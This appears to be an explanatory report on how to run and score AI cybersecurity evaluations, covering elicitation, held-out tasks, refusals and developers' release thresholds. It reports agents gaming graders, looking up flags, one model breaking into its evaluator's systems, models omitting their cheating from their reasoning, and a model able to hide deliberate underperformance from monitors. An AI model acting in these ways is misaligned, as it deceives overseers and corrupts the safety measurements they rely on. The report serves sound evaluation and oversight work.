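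Improvements carry over to new tasks when they correct a general failure. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026), rules that stopped the agent from repeating useless actions and made it check that an action was possible produced gains that held up on new types of task in the same simulated household. Gains have carried over less well on command-line tasks. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) cites a study in which rewritten scaffolds gained little on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks and did no better than the original agent given more runs at the same cost. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), the gains from one tuning method carried over weakly or became losses when new Terminal-Bench tasks were introduced.

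Some evidence also suggests that reusing test tasks does less harm than statisticians feared. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews work in which researchers built new test sets for well-known machine-learning benchmarks. Accuracy dropped on the new sets, but models that improved on the old sets mostly improved on the new ones too. This is weak reassurance for security evaluations, because they have only a few dozen tasks, while those benchmarks had thousands of test examples.

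### A procedure for elicitation

An evaluator can combine thorough elicitation with an unbiased score by working in this order:

1. *Choose whom the test represents.* This might be a criminal with public tools and $500, or a state team with months to prepare. The choice determines the token budget, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. AISI distinguishes attackers by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the field and their computing resources.

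2. *Set a baseline.* The evaluator runs an ordinary agent several times on every task in the *development set*, the tasks set aside for improving the setup. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint security test by UK, EU and Australian government bodies. They agreed on a baseline of ten runs per task, 2.5 million tokens, a temperature of 0.7 and access to a command line and Python.

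3. *Read the failed runs.* According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), researchers at Transluce improved performance on a security evaluation by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. AISI found that it had underestimated models because some refused outright and others quietly stopped working on the task. If a language model reads the records, it should get them in full, since the developers of an automated tuning tool found in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) that heavily shortened summaries led to worse diagnoses.

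4. *Fix obstacles on the development set.* A good fix should help on tasks the evaluator has never seen. In the Shark challenge, where agents failed because they never tried a folder called "uploads", the evaluator could tell the agent to use the standard tools for finding folders. Mentioning "uploads" in the prompt would solve Shark and little else. Some fixes help on one task and hurt on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may make fewer mistakes on short tasks but run out of tokens on long ones.

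5. *Test changes with repeated runs.* In the joint test, the evaluators changed one setting at a time, which shows what each change does but not how changes work together. More rounds barely helped the agent of Wei and colleagues, for instance, while it still made formatting errors and overfilled its memory. Evaluators should therefore also test promising changes in combination. They should keep a list of failed changes too, because the tuning tool in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* kept rediscovering similar fixes when it had no such list.

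6. *Freeze the setup.* Before running any held-out task, the evaluator writes down the model version, prompts, tools, budget, number of runs, scoring rule and planned analysis. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, includes this kind of advance registration.

7. *Score the setup once on held-out tasks, with fresh runs.* Running the baseline on the same tasks also gives an unbiased estimate of the gain from elicitation. If the evaluator sees the result, improves the scaffold and tests again, the held-out set has become a second development set.

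In step 5, the evaluator can keep a change without proving that it is useful. When Hu and Tang's program accepted only statistically significant improvements on the question-sorting task, two models finished 7 and 12 points lower than when it accepted any improvement. Because the final score comes from new tasks, keeping a useless change can't inflate it. A harmful change can lower it, so the evaluator should check that the finished setup beats the baseline on the development set.

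Scores can leak information about the tasks even if the person or program improving the scaffold never sees them. *VERSE* (2026) describes a tuning tool that receives only losses and summaries of outcomes from a separate set of validation tasks. Each result influences the next version of the scaffold, so the chosen version can still fit those tasks too well. The paper cites an upper bound on this bias, which works out to 17 points for a choice among ten setups based on 40 tasks, about twice the 8.6 points expected in the example above. Current tuning research therefore often computes the final score on another set of tasks. *ActiveSaddler* (2026), for example, uses separate training, development and test sets.

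### How many tasks to hold out

*Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the most specific advice on dividing tasks. The guide, which government bodies from nine countries and the EU published, suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score.

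With only 40 tasks, the suggested shares leave 8 to 12 for the final score. If the evaluator runs ten held-out tasks five times each, and the within-task and between-task variances are both 0.125, the 95% interval for tasks of this kind is about ±24 points. With 20 held-out tasks, it is ±17 points. The shares suit large question sets much better than small security ones. The network calls them a rule of thumb and stresses that the absolute number of tasks matters more.

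An evaluator with few private tasks can tune the agent on public ones and keep all the private ones for the final score. The setup may then suit the private tasks less well, so the score could be too low, but choosing the setup on public tasks won't have inflated it.

Evaluators can also rotate which tasks they hold out. For example, they can divide 40 tasks into four groups, tune the agent on three, score it on the fourth, and repeat until each group has been held out. All 40 tasks then count towards the score. The tuning has to be automatic, because a person who has read the failed runs would carry that knowledge into later rounds, when some of those tasks are held out. The score also measures the tuning method rather than any one of the four scaffolds it produced.

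Held-out tasks should not be near copies of development tasks. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) runs its routine tests on 200 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, chosen to represent the rest. If a final score covered all 1,507, inflating the score on those 200 by 10 points would raise the total by only 1.3 points. But CyberGym has about eight tasks per software project, so many of the other tasks probably involve a program that the model's developers had already studied. Putting all of a project's tasks in either the development set or the held-out set would avoid this.

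### What the guidance requires

AISI's July 2025 protocol, written for its own researchers, calls for a baseline, a planned type of analysis and a pilot study, and warns against letting test data leak into tuning. Researchers must report failed attempts as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI treats the more creative parts of elicitation as "evolving norms".

The International Network wrote its guide for outside evaluators who test models for governments and businesses. The Network wants them to record every change, the reason for it and its effect. The guide formally excludes tests of agents, although the Network thinks many of the practices apply to them. For the additional problems that agents raise, such as scaffold design, the guide refers readers to other documents, including a protocol from METR.

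In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft of NIST AI 800-2, which covers agents as well as models. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, evaluators following the draft should consider comparability, resemblance to real use, cost and "performance optimization", its term for elicitation. The researchers object that the draft presents repeated runs mainly as a way to increase precision. They want NIST to make repetition a basic requirement, and use five runs per task themselves. They also found that agents can fail when someone rewords an instruction without changing its meaning. An evaluator who has tuned a prompt carefully should therefore try a few rewordings before assuming that an attacker's own prompt would work equally well.

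The documents differ mainly on how far elicitation should go. AISI wants to know the most a model can do. The network wants evaluators to elicit the level of ability their question is about, while NIST's draft weighs elicitation against comparability and cost.

The advice to separate tuning from scoring has the best support, from both statistical theory and experiments by Hu and Tang and by Ding and colleagues. The support for reading failed runs comes from individual examples, but some of the gains were large and the fixes took little effort. The evidence supports each step separately but doesn't show how close the whole procedure comes to measuring the most a model can do.

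### When to stop

In its checklist, AISI tells researchers to exhaust the prompting techniques that could improve performance, but they can always try another prompt. Evaluators therefore tend to stop when the score on the development set stops rising. A plateau may mean that the model has reached its limit or that the evaluator has run out of ideas. Palisade's researchers had little left to gain on InterCode-CTF, but an outside team later far outperformed them in the Cyber Apocalypse competition.

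Chance can also make scores appear to plateau. With 40 tasks and five runs each, an evaluator can reliably detect only gains of about 10 points or more. Five changes that each add 3 points might all look useless, although together they add 15. Comparing the latest setup with the original baseline, as well as with the previous version, would probably reveal the gain.

The remaining failures help show whether the evaluator's elicitation or the model's ability is limiting the score. If runs still end in refusals, formatting errors or missing programs, the evaluator has more work to do. If the agent has the right tools and information but keeps misunderstanding the flaw, the model is more likely to be at its limit. Another team might still find an approach that works, so giving a fresh team a fixed amount of time is a better test.

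Evaluators can also test their elicitation procedure on a model with a known hidden ability, such as one trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If they can't recover the ability without the password, they may also miss abilities in ordinary models.

None of these checks rules out a better setup, so it makes sense to set the amount of effort in advance and report it with the score. "No setup we found in 100 hours solved more than 40% of the tasks" is a claim that others can check and improve on.

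### Maximum effort or realistic effort?

*UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argued that evaluators must "elicit the full capabilities of a model as far as possible" to judge the risk. An evaluation may last weeks, while attackers can keep improving their tools for as long as the model is available.

The objection to full elicitation is that few attackers resemble an expert evaluation team. A score that took specialists 500 hours to achieve may be a poor measure of what a novice could do. Matching the effort to a realistic attacker avoids this problem, but someone then has to decide how much skill, time and money that attacker has.

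Realistic elicitation effort should include any tools the attacker could obtain, even if the attacker couldn't build them. A novice who can't build a good scaffold may be able to download one, or use an ordinary programming agent like the one that matched a specialised agent in Palisade's first competition. What a novice can obtain depends largely on how quickly skilled developers' work spreads.

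The two approaches measure different things, and an evaluator who has the resources should report both scores. If a model solves 20% of tasks with public tools and 60% after expert work, most of the danger comes from skilled groups or from tools they might share. When a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the higher score should matter more, because the developer can't take the weights back. The lower score is more relevant for a model that the developer can monitor and withdraw, provided the evaluator repeats the test as public tools improve.

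### Equal effort or best effort for each model?

The same problem arises when evaluators compare models. The International Network recommends always using the same scoring criteria for every model, but says that whether to use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose. If a prompt works badly with one model, the result is weak evidence of what that model could do with a better prompt.

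Using one setup for all models shows which model is best in that setup. But if the evaluator developed the scaffold with last year's model, the older model has an advantage. Looking for the best setup for each model avoids this, but the evaluator may work harder on some models than on others. Suppose two models are equally good and no setup is better than any other. If the evaluator picks the best of 20 setups for one model and the best of three for the other, on 40 tasks with one run each, the first will appear about 5.7 points better. Scoring the chosen setups on held-out tasks removes that bias, but a model still gains a real advantage if the evaluator searches longer for a setup that suits it.

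A reasonable compromise is to give each model the same tuning procedure, budget and development tasks, and let the resulting setups differ. The evaluator can also run every model in every final setup. If the ranking is the same in every setup, it probably doesn't depend on which model each setup was tuned for. If the ranking changes, the evaluator should report results for each combination of model and setup instead of naming a single winner.

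### How to estimate a safety margin

Better scaffolds may appear after a model is evaluated, while the decision to release it usually still stands. Evaluators can allow for this by adding a margin to the score.

Evaluators can estimate the margin from older models by comparing a model's score in its first evaluation with the best score anyone has since achieved with that model on the same tasks and with the same number of attempts. The gap was large for GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF, but the original scaffold was so limited that a careful evaluation today should need a smaller margin.

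Another method estimates the margin from AISI's figure that elicitation can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post, suggests testing smaller and weaker models to learn how the score rises with training compute. Suppose the score rises by 6 points per doubling, and the new model scores 40%. Five times the compute is 2.3 doublings and 20 times is 4.3, so the margin would be 14 to 26 points and the model might eventually reach 54% to 66%.

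That estimate is rough because AISI's range isn't specific to security tasks and an evaluator who has already elicited well has less left to gain. The margin also doesn't cover sampling error, so a cautious evaluator would add the margin to the upper end of the confidence interval instead of to the score. With 20 held-out tasks and an interval of ±17 points, a score of 40% would mean planning for 57% before adding any margin.

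## Which successes and failures should count?

Extra runs reduce chance error, but they don't correct mistakes in scoring. Suppose an agent solves 60% of tasks when it tries but refuses to start in a third of its runs. If refusals count as failures, its score will settle at 40%, however many runs are added. Successes can mislead too, because a program that checks only the flag gives the same credit to an agent that copied the answer from a website as to one that broke into the system.

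### Failures that don't show a lack of ability

AISI ran nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, ten times on each of 71 CTF tasks and analysed the 6,390 *transcripts*, the full records of the agents' messages, commands and results. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that in at least 30% of one model's runs, the model never engaged with the task. It repeated variants of the same apology, usually submitting them as flags, in transcripts about 800 messages long. These runs ended at a token or memory limit, so an evaluator who checked only how they ended would have missed the refusals.

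Three other models gave up less openly. After a first attempt, they called the task impossible, asked the user for help or told the user what to do. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) found in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* that a search for typical phrases can miss such cases. They had a language model sort runs into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance without an open refusal, and persistent refusal. Its labels were 99% accurate on 400 runs.

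| Cause of failure | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Broken environment | Missing programs, unreachable targets, errors from the provider | Repair it and rerun; if nobody can solve the task, remove it for every agent |
| Time-out | The log shows which limit ended the run | Count a failure under that budget, unless the evaluator's equipment caused the delay |
| Refusal | The agent declines or stops working on the task | Count a failure when testing the model as sold; report it separately when testing ability |

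Whether evaluators should rerun a task after a refusal depends on the attacker they are modeling. If a model refuses 60% of the time and solves the task half the time when it doesn't refuse, one attempt succeeds 20% of the time. An attacker who restarts after every refusal raises that to 50%, provided the model's provider doesn't close the account.

Restarting doesn't help if the model always refuses the same tasks. Suppose an agent would solve 80% of the easy half of a test and 20% of the hard half if it tried, but it refuses every hard task. Its true ability is 50%, but it scores 80% if the evaluator excludes refusals and 40% if the evaluator counts them as failures. To measure the 50%, the evaluator needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

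A model might also fail on purpose, and this may not be apparent from the transcript, so a suspicious failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### Excluding runs after seeing the results

Evaluators usually look for faults in failed runs, which can bias the score. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 runs, and a harmless network error occurs in ten of the successes and ten of the failures. An evaluator who reads only the failures will find ten with the error and exclude them, which raises the score from 50% to 56%. Rerunning those ten instead would add about five successes and raise the score to about 55%. Excluding all 20 runs with the error leaves the score at 50%.

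Even an exclusion rule that treats successes and failures alike can introduce bias. A server outage is more likely to interrupt a long run than a short one, so excluding every interrupted run leaves quick successes overrepresented.

Evaluators can check whether excluding runs matters by calculating the score without them and again with them counted as failures. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks under three prompts. It excluded one model's results under one prompt because the model had ended 18 of the 23 tasks within six messages. Under that prompt, the remaining models solved an average of 36.0% of tasks without cheating. Counting the excluded runs as failures would have lowered the average to 34.4%, so the exclusion made little difference.

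### Correct flags without an attack

An agent can find a flag by accident, remember it from a published solution, look it up or take a prohibited shortcut. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, introduce CTF-ABACUS, a system that uses language models to work out from a transcript where a flag came from. They applied it to 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges. After excluding 47 runs they couldn't evaluate, they had 1,056 correct flags.

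| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out an attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked it out in its reasoning, as a human reviewer confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Found it exposed, with no attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered it or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Other or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Counting only the flags obtained through attacks lowers the models' scores by 17 to 23 percentage points. That rule is too strict, because an agent that deciphers a code in its reasoning has shown real skill. If flags found that way also count, the average drop shrinks from about 21 points to 12.

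Milner and colleagues also report that the stricter rule changes the ranking of the models. But the drops in score differ by only about five points between models, so only models already within about five points of each other can have changed places. With one attempt per challenge, gaps that small could be due to chance.

In two of their examples, the environment was broken. DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was meant to examine, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag from memory. Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach its target and found the flag in the organisers' published solution. Broken environments can therefore cause false successes as well as false failures.

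The judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, sometimes make mistakes. Security researchers who reviewed 92 runs without seeing the verdicts agreed with 93.5% of the judges' verdicts of a genuine attack and 86.7% of their verdicts that the target exposed the flag without a demonstrated attack. At those rates, the researchers would dispute about 50 of the 770 attacks and 20 of the 151 exposed flags. The judges also had no reference solutions to show what each challenge's designer intended. In an easy challenge, the intended solution may be to find readable text in a file, and Milner and colleagues concede that even a human can't always tell.

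A transcript cannot show whether an agent discovered an attack or recalled a published solution and carried it out, because the two look the same. New challenges are a better test. Milner and colleagues cite results from *CTFusion* (2026), in which agents solved 14.4% of a reused set of challenges but 6.3% of those in live competitions. Memory may explain part of that gap, but the live challenges may also have been harder.

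### How often do agents cheat?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used language models to search its old transcripts for cheating. In their 2025 account of the results, Hamin and Edelman distinguish two kinds. In *solution contamination*, the agent gets information that reveals the answer. In *grader gaming*, it satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task. They found that cheating succeeded in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and at least 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on publicly known flaws. In some of the CVE-Bench cases, agents knocked the server offline without using the flaw being tested. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. For example, agents often tried to guess Cybench flags but never guessed correctly.

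AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, is a similar analysis of its own security tests. It found that every model checked tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports five models and a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. It reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has affected those results.

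Asking the models was not a reliable check. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. One model, given a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems and set off a security alert.

Kouremetis and colleagues report a far higher figure for cheating than Hamin and Edelman. With web search available and no rule against cheating, 78 of 210 successes (37.1%) involved cheating. But they counted every success in a run that contained an attempt to cheat, even if the agent went on to solve the task properly. Hamin and Edelman counted only runs that succeeded because of cheating, and they divided by all runs, not just successes.

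The results with anti-cheating instructions suggest that many of the 78 successes that involved cheating didn't depend on it. Under the strictest instructions, successes without any cheating rose from 132 to 174, while the total fell only from 210 to 185. Only 2 of GPT-5.4's 10 successes were free of cheating, so Kouremetis and colleagues say that cheating inflated its score fivefold. But under a milder instruction not to cheat, GPT-5.4 solved 9 tasks without cheating. A run that includes cheating is therefore poor evidence of whether the agent could have solved the task without it.

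### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Most of the tasks involved software, not security. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same type of scaffold, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

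| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR normally counts such runs as failures, which makes the estimate too low if the model could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

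The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. More runs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show which treatment was right. To find that out, METR would need to close the loopholes and test the model again.

### What transcript review costs

*Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that many of the transcripts from AISI's security tests were as long as a novel. Even at ten minutes each, reviewing the transcripts from five runs on each of 71 tasks would take about 59 hours for a single model.

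Language models can do much of the transcript review. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three models receive the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of behaviours to look for, and the system combines their verdicts. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable on CTF tasks, which is a reason to be cautious about CTF-ABACUS's judges. Kouremetis and colleagues found that a single AI judge often missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. They added an automatic search for suspicious commands and had a person settle the remaining disagreements.

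Extracting recorded facts from a run, such as prompts, settings and human interventions, needs no judgement. *Transect* (2026), a tool for reviewing very long runs, does this without a language model and uses models only to classify behaviour.

An evaluator who can't review every transcript can start with the most suspicious ones. Dubois and colleagues suggest checking unusually short successes, runs that nearly reached a limit, and agents that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones. This is a good way to find problems, but estimating how common they are requires a random sample. If a careful reviewer checks 59 randomly chosen successes and finds no shortcuts, shortcuts probably account for less than 5% of all successes. The evaluator should also review failures, because correcting false successes alone can only lower the score.

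### Fixing the rules in advance

An evaluator who decides what counts as cheating after seeing the scores can favour one model without meaning to. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends telling the agent every rule that the evaluator will enforce, and no others. CAISI's own prompts had not done this. They didn't forbid looking up solutions on Cybench, and on CVE-Bench they forbade looking up any further information, although human researchers would normally inspect the program's source code.

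Rules can also be too strict. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20 of 23 tasks without cheating when Kouremetis and colleagues gave it a short instruction, but only 14 when they gave it a longer one that listed prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure. The model may have avoided legitimate steps that resembled prohibited ones. But this was the largest drop of any model, so chance may explain part of it.

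Removing a shortcut is better than arguing afterwards about how to score the runs that used it. CAISI now limits internet access in its security tests to software packages and approved websites. If some runs still involve cheating, it suggests discarding them if they are rare and scoring them as failures if they are common. The evaluator should choose between these before the test, because discarding runs can remove the hardest tasks, as it did for METR. Scoring the affected runs as failures is the better default for ranking models. To find out what a model can do, the evaluator should also rerun the affected tasks with the shortcut closed.

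Publishing the number of runs in each category (solved, solved with a shortcut, failed, timed out, refused and broken) lets readers recalculate the score using a different scoring rule.

### Can an unintended route show skill?

An agent that gets in through a flaw the designer overlooked has still broken into the target. Shi and colleagues accept such results in vulnerability finding, and real attackers would use whichever flaw they found. A useful test is whether the same route would work outside the evaluation. A company's network would not contain the evaluation's answer file, so finding one left in the test environment shows little about the agent's ability to attack such a network.

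Successes that involve looking things up are harder to judge. *CTFusion* treats web search as a normal part of solving CTF challenges, but counts relying on a published solution as cheating. That distinction makes sense when the challenge stands in for an unknown flaw, but if the flaw is publicly known, a real attacker may well find published attack code, so forbidding the agent to use it could understate the danger.

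Which results should count also depends on what the test is meant to measure. An agent that overloads a server has shown that it can take the server offline, but not that it can exploit the flaw the task was about.

Breaking into the evaluator's own systems may take more skill than the task. It should still count as a failure on the task, because otherwise the score would mix two abilities. But the evaluator should report it separately and prominently, since a model that attacks systems outside its assignment may be more dangerous than one that solves a few more challenges.

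## What do published evaluations report, and how do safety decisions use it?

Developers usually publish the results of their security tests in a *system card*, a document that describes a new model's abilities, faults and safeguards. The scores help them decide whether the model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Recent cards explain some scores well, but for others a reader can't tell how many runs or tokens the model was given.

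### Early reports: many attempts at few tasks

Around the start of 2025, evaluators often reported pass@k with a large k. The joint UK and US report on OpenAI's o1 used pass@10, OpenAI used pass@12 for o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic used pass@30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model with a 10% chance of solving each task on a single attempt would score 65% on pass@10, 72% on pass@12 and 96% on pass@30.

OpenAI estimated pass@12 from 16 runs per task. With the unbiased estimator, a single lucky success in those 16 runs raises a task's estimated pass@12 from 0% to 75%.

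The task sets were also small. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' safety tests, lists the tasks Anthropic used in mid-2025: 22 on cryptography, 15 on websites, 9 on exploiting flaws, 8 on analysing compiled programs and 4 on networks, plus three cyber ranges and 39 Cybench challenges. With only four network tasks, one more success raises that category's score by 25 percentage points.

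### What the 2026 reports state

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes six automated security tests. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) puts its scores in one table and most of the test conditions in appendices.

| | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Meta on Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and runs | 22 to 869 tasks in five tests, no number in the text for the sixth; five runs per task on ExploitBench, four on SRE-Bench, no number in the text for the others | sample sizes in an appendix |
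| Token budget and scaffold | a cap on ExploitGym, with no figure in the text; Codex for tests led by experts, no scaffold named in the text for the automated tests | configurations and scaffolds in an appendix |
| Type of score | differs from test to test | pass@1 for the five technical tests |
| Intervals | none in the text on security | in an appendix |
| Refusals | no rule in the text on security | removed before scoring |
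| External testing | Irregular, on three sets of security challenges | outside tests of resistance to misuse |

The UK AI Security Institute gives the number of runs and the token budget below its charts. It averages five runs per CTF task, or ten for models older than GPT-5, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the set has 95 tasks at four difficulty levels. On the expert level, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%.

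Those percentages, and the 52.4% and 48.6% scored by two other models, are all consistent with 105 runs per model, which would be five runs on each of 21 tasks. GPT-5.5's lead would then be three runs out of 105, or about 3 percentage points. If the within-task variance is 0.125, run-to-run variation alone gives the difference between the two scores a standard error of about 5 points, so the lead is too small to show that GPT-5.5 is better even on these tasks.

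Anthropic has used 35 of the 40 Cybench tasks that Zhang and colleagues collected, because its systems couldn't run the other five. It ran each task 30 times for Claude Opus 4.6 and 10 times for Mythos Preview. Its more recent system cards rely on harder tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports five security evaluations and tests by AISI on cyber ranges. In September, Anthropic compared Claude Mythos 5.1 with Opus 5 on tests that include ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which OpenAI also uses.

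Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, is the longest of the recent documents and has separate sections on elicitation and independent testing. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, puts it at 217 pages and complains that he had no way to tell what some of the scores meant.

### Why the percentages can't be compared

Even within one report, two scores of nearly 100% can mean different things.

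| Test and evaluator | Tasks | Runs per task | What the score counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, OpenAI | 41 | 5 | progress made in any of the runs | Astra, 100% |
| SRE-Bench, OpenAI | 262 | 4 | tasks solved at least once | Astra, 99.2% |
| Cybench, Anthropic | 35 | 30 | average success rate | Claude Opus 4.6, 100% |

ExploitBench asks an agent to turn a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into a working attack. The scoring program checks for 16 signs of progress and combines those found across all five runs. A task counts as complete if any one run achieves full control, so an agent could fail four out of five runs on every task and still score 100%. Opus 4.6's score of 100% on Cybench, by contrast, means that it solved practically every task in practically every run.

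SRE-Bench tests whether an agent can work out what a program does without its source code. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. The choice of score matters more on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios from Irregular, where Astra solved nine at least once but had an average success rate of 59%.

Two evaluators can also report very different scores for the same model on the same metric. Meta reports a pass@1 of 95.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 on Cybench, while Kassianik and colleagues measured 74.4% with a spending cap of $2.10 per run. Meta aims for maximum elicitation and removes refusals before scoring. Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals as failures.

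In one of OpenAI's biology tests, whether Astra scores above or below experts depends on how refusals are counted. Astra answered 63.3% of the 60 questions correctly, below the expert score of 80% that OpenAI uses for comparison. OpenAI also reports a score of 90.0%, which counts every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct. Removing those answers, as Meta does with refusals, would give 86%. OpenAI chose the highest figure because it wanted an upper limit on what the model might know.

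### How sure must a developer be before acting?

A developer's safety policy typically sets thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The policy also needs a rule for uncertain results, such as when a threshold applies to any model that can finish a certain cyber range in at least 20% of attempts and a new model finishes it in one of ten runs.

One success in ten runs gives a central estimate of 10%, but it is compatible with a true success rate of up to 39% (the exact one-sided 95% limit). A developer who acts on the central estimate would treat the model as below the threshold, while one who acts on the upper limit would treat it as above. Ten successes in 100 runs would give the same central estimate but an upper limit of about 16%, so the model would fall below the threshold under both rules.

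The table shows how often each rule would give the wrong result for a dangerous model, which finishes the range in 30% of attempts, and for a safer one, which finishes it in 5%.

| The model passes if | Runs | Dangerous model passes | Safer model is restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| the central estimate is below 20% | 10 | 15% | 9% |
| the central estimate is below 20% | 60 | 3% | almost never |
| the upper limit is below 20% | 10 | never | always |
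| the upper limit is below 20% | 14 | 0.7% | 51% |
| the upper limit is below 20% | 60 | 0.02% | 3% |

With ten runs, no model can pass under the upper-limit rule, because the upper limit is 26% even if the model fails the task in all ten. This gives the developer a reason to pay for more runs. A rule based on the central estimate does not, and a developer who wants to release a model may even benefit from a small test, since a dangerous model is more likely to pass it by luck.

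The right rule depends on what each mistake costs. If D is the probability that the model is above the threshold, restricting it is the better choice when

D × (cost of a missed danger) > (1 − D) × (cost of a needless restriction).

If every success rate was equally likely before the test, one success in ten gives D = 32%. Restriction is then worthwhile if a missed danger is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a needless restriction. A developer who restricts whenever D exceeds 5% treats a missed danger as 19 times as bad as a needless restriction.

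These calculations account only for chance. A developer may also doubt whether its elicitation was good enough or whether its tasks resemble real attacks. The model may also have failed on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could hide deliberate failure from the company's monitors when told to, and concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model doing so.

Because of these other doubts, developers often ask whether they can rule out that the model is above the threshold. This question covers every source of doubt, but no test can remove all doubt, so a developer could always answer "no". To use this question as a decision rule, the developer has to say before the test what evidence would be enough, such as repeated failure on easier tasks that any dangerous model should solve.

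Google has used an early-warning threshold, set below the actual capability level, to allow for uncertainty. In its November 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute describes a model that had crossed this threshold for helping attackers, although Google judged that it had not reached the capability level itself. A lower threshold leaves time to prepare safeguards, as long as the gap between the two is larger than the likely error in the score.

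### What developers decided in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but couldn't rule it out.

A model reaches OpenAI's highest level, "Critical", if it can develop working attacks without human help on previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. By 3 September it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

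In the meantime, OpenAI tightened its internal controls and paused any work with Astra that did not comply with them. If it had waited for a positive finding, people inside the company might have used the model under weaker controls for almost four more weeks. The precaution turned out to be justified, but one case is not enough to tell how often such precautions are needless.

The public evidence for the final rating consists mainly of demonstrations. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra first broke into a browser after 29 hours, but that version of the browser turned out to lack some of the usual protections. After another 12 hours, Astra had an attack that worked on the official release. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

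Two successes are only weak evidence that Astra can attack "many" such systems. Irregular's tests on real software and hardware gave mixed evidence. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and attacked unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, adds that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved and that neither model solved any in the hardest category. OpenAI's rating was therefore a cautious judgement. OpenAI gives indicative pass marks for most of its biology tests but none in its text on the security tests, so outsiders can't check which result would have led to a different rating.

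Meta also couldn't rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 reaches the company's "high" level in cybersecurity. The model solved 92.9% of Cybench but only 0.8% of ExploitGym and 0.5% of CyScenarioBench. In one passage, Meta says the model "demonstrated" abilities of that level, which is a stronger claim about the test results than the "cannot rule out" it uses elsewhere. Meta's safeguards are the same under either wording.

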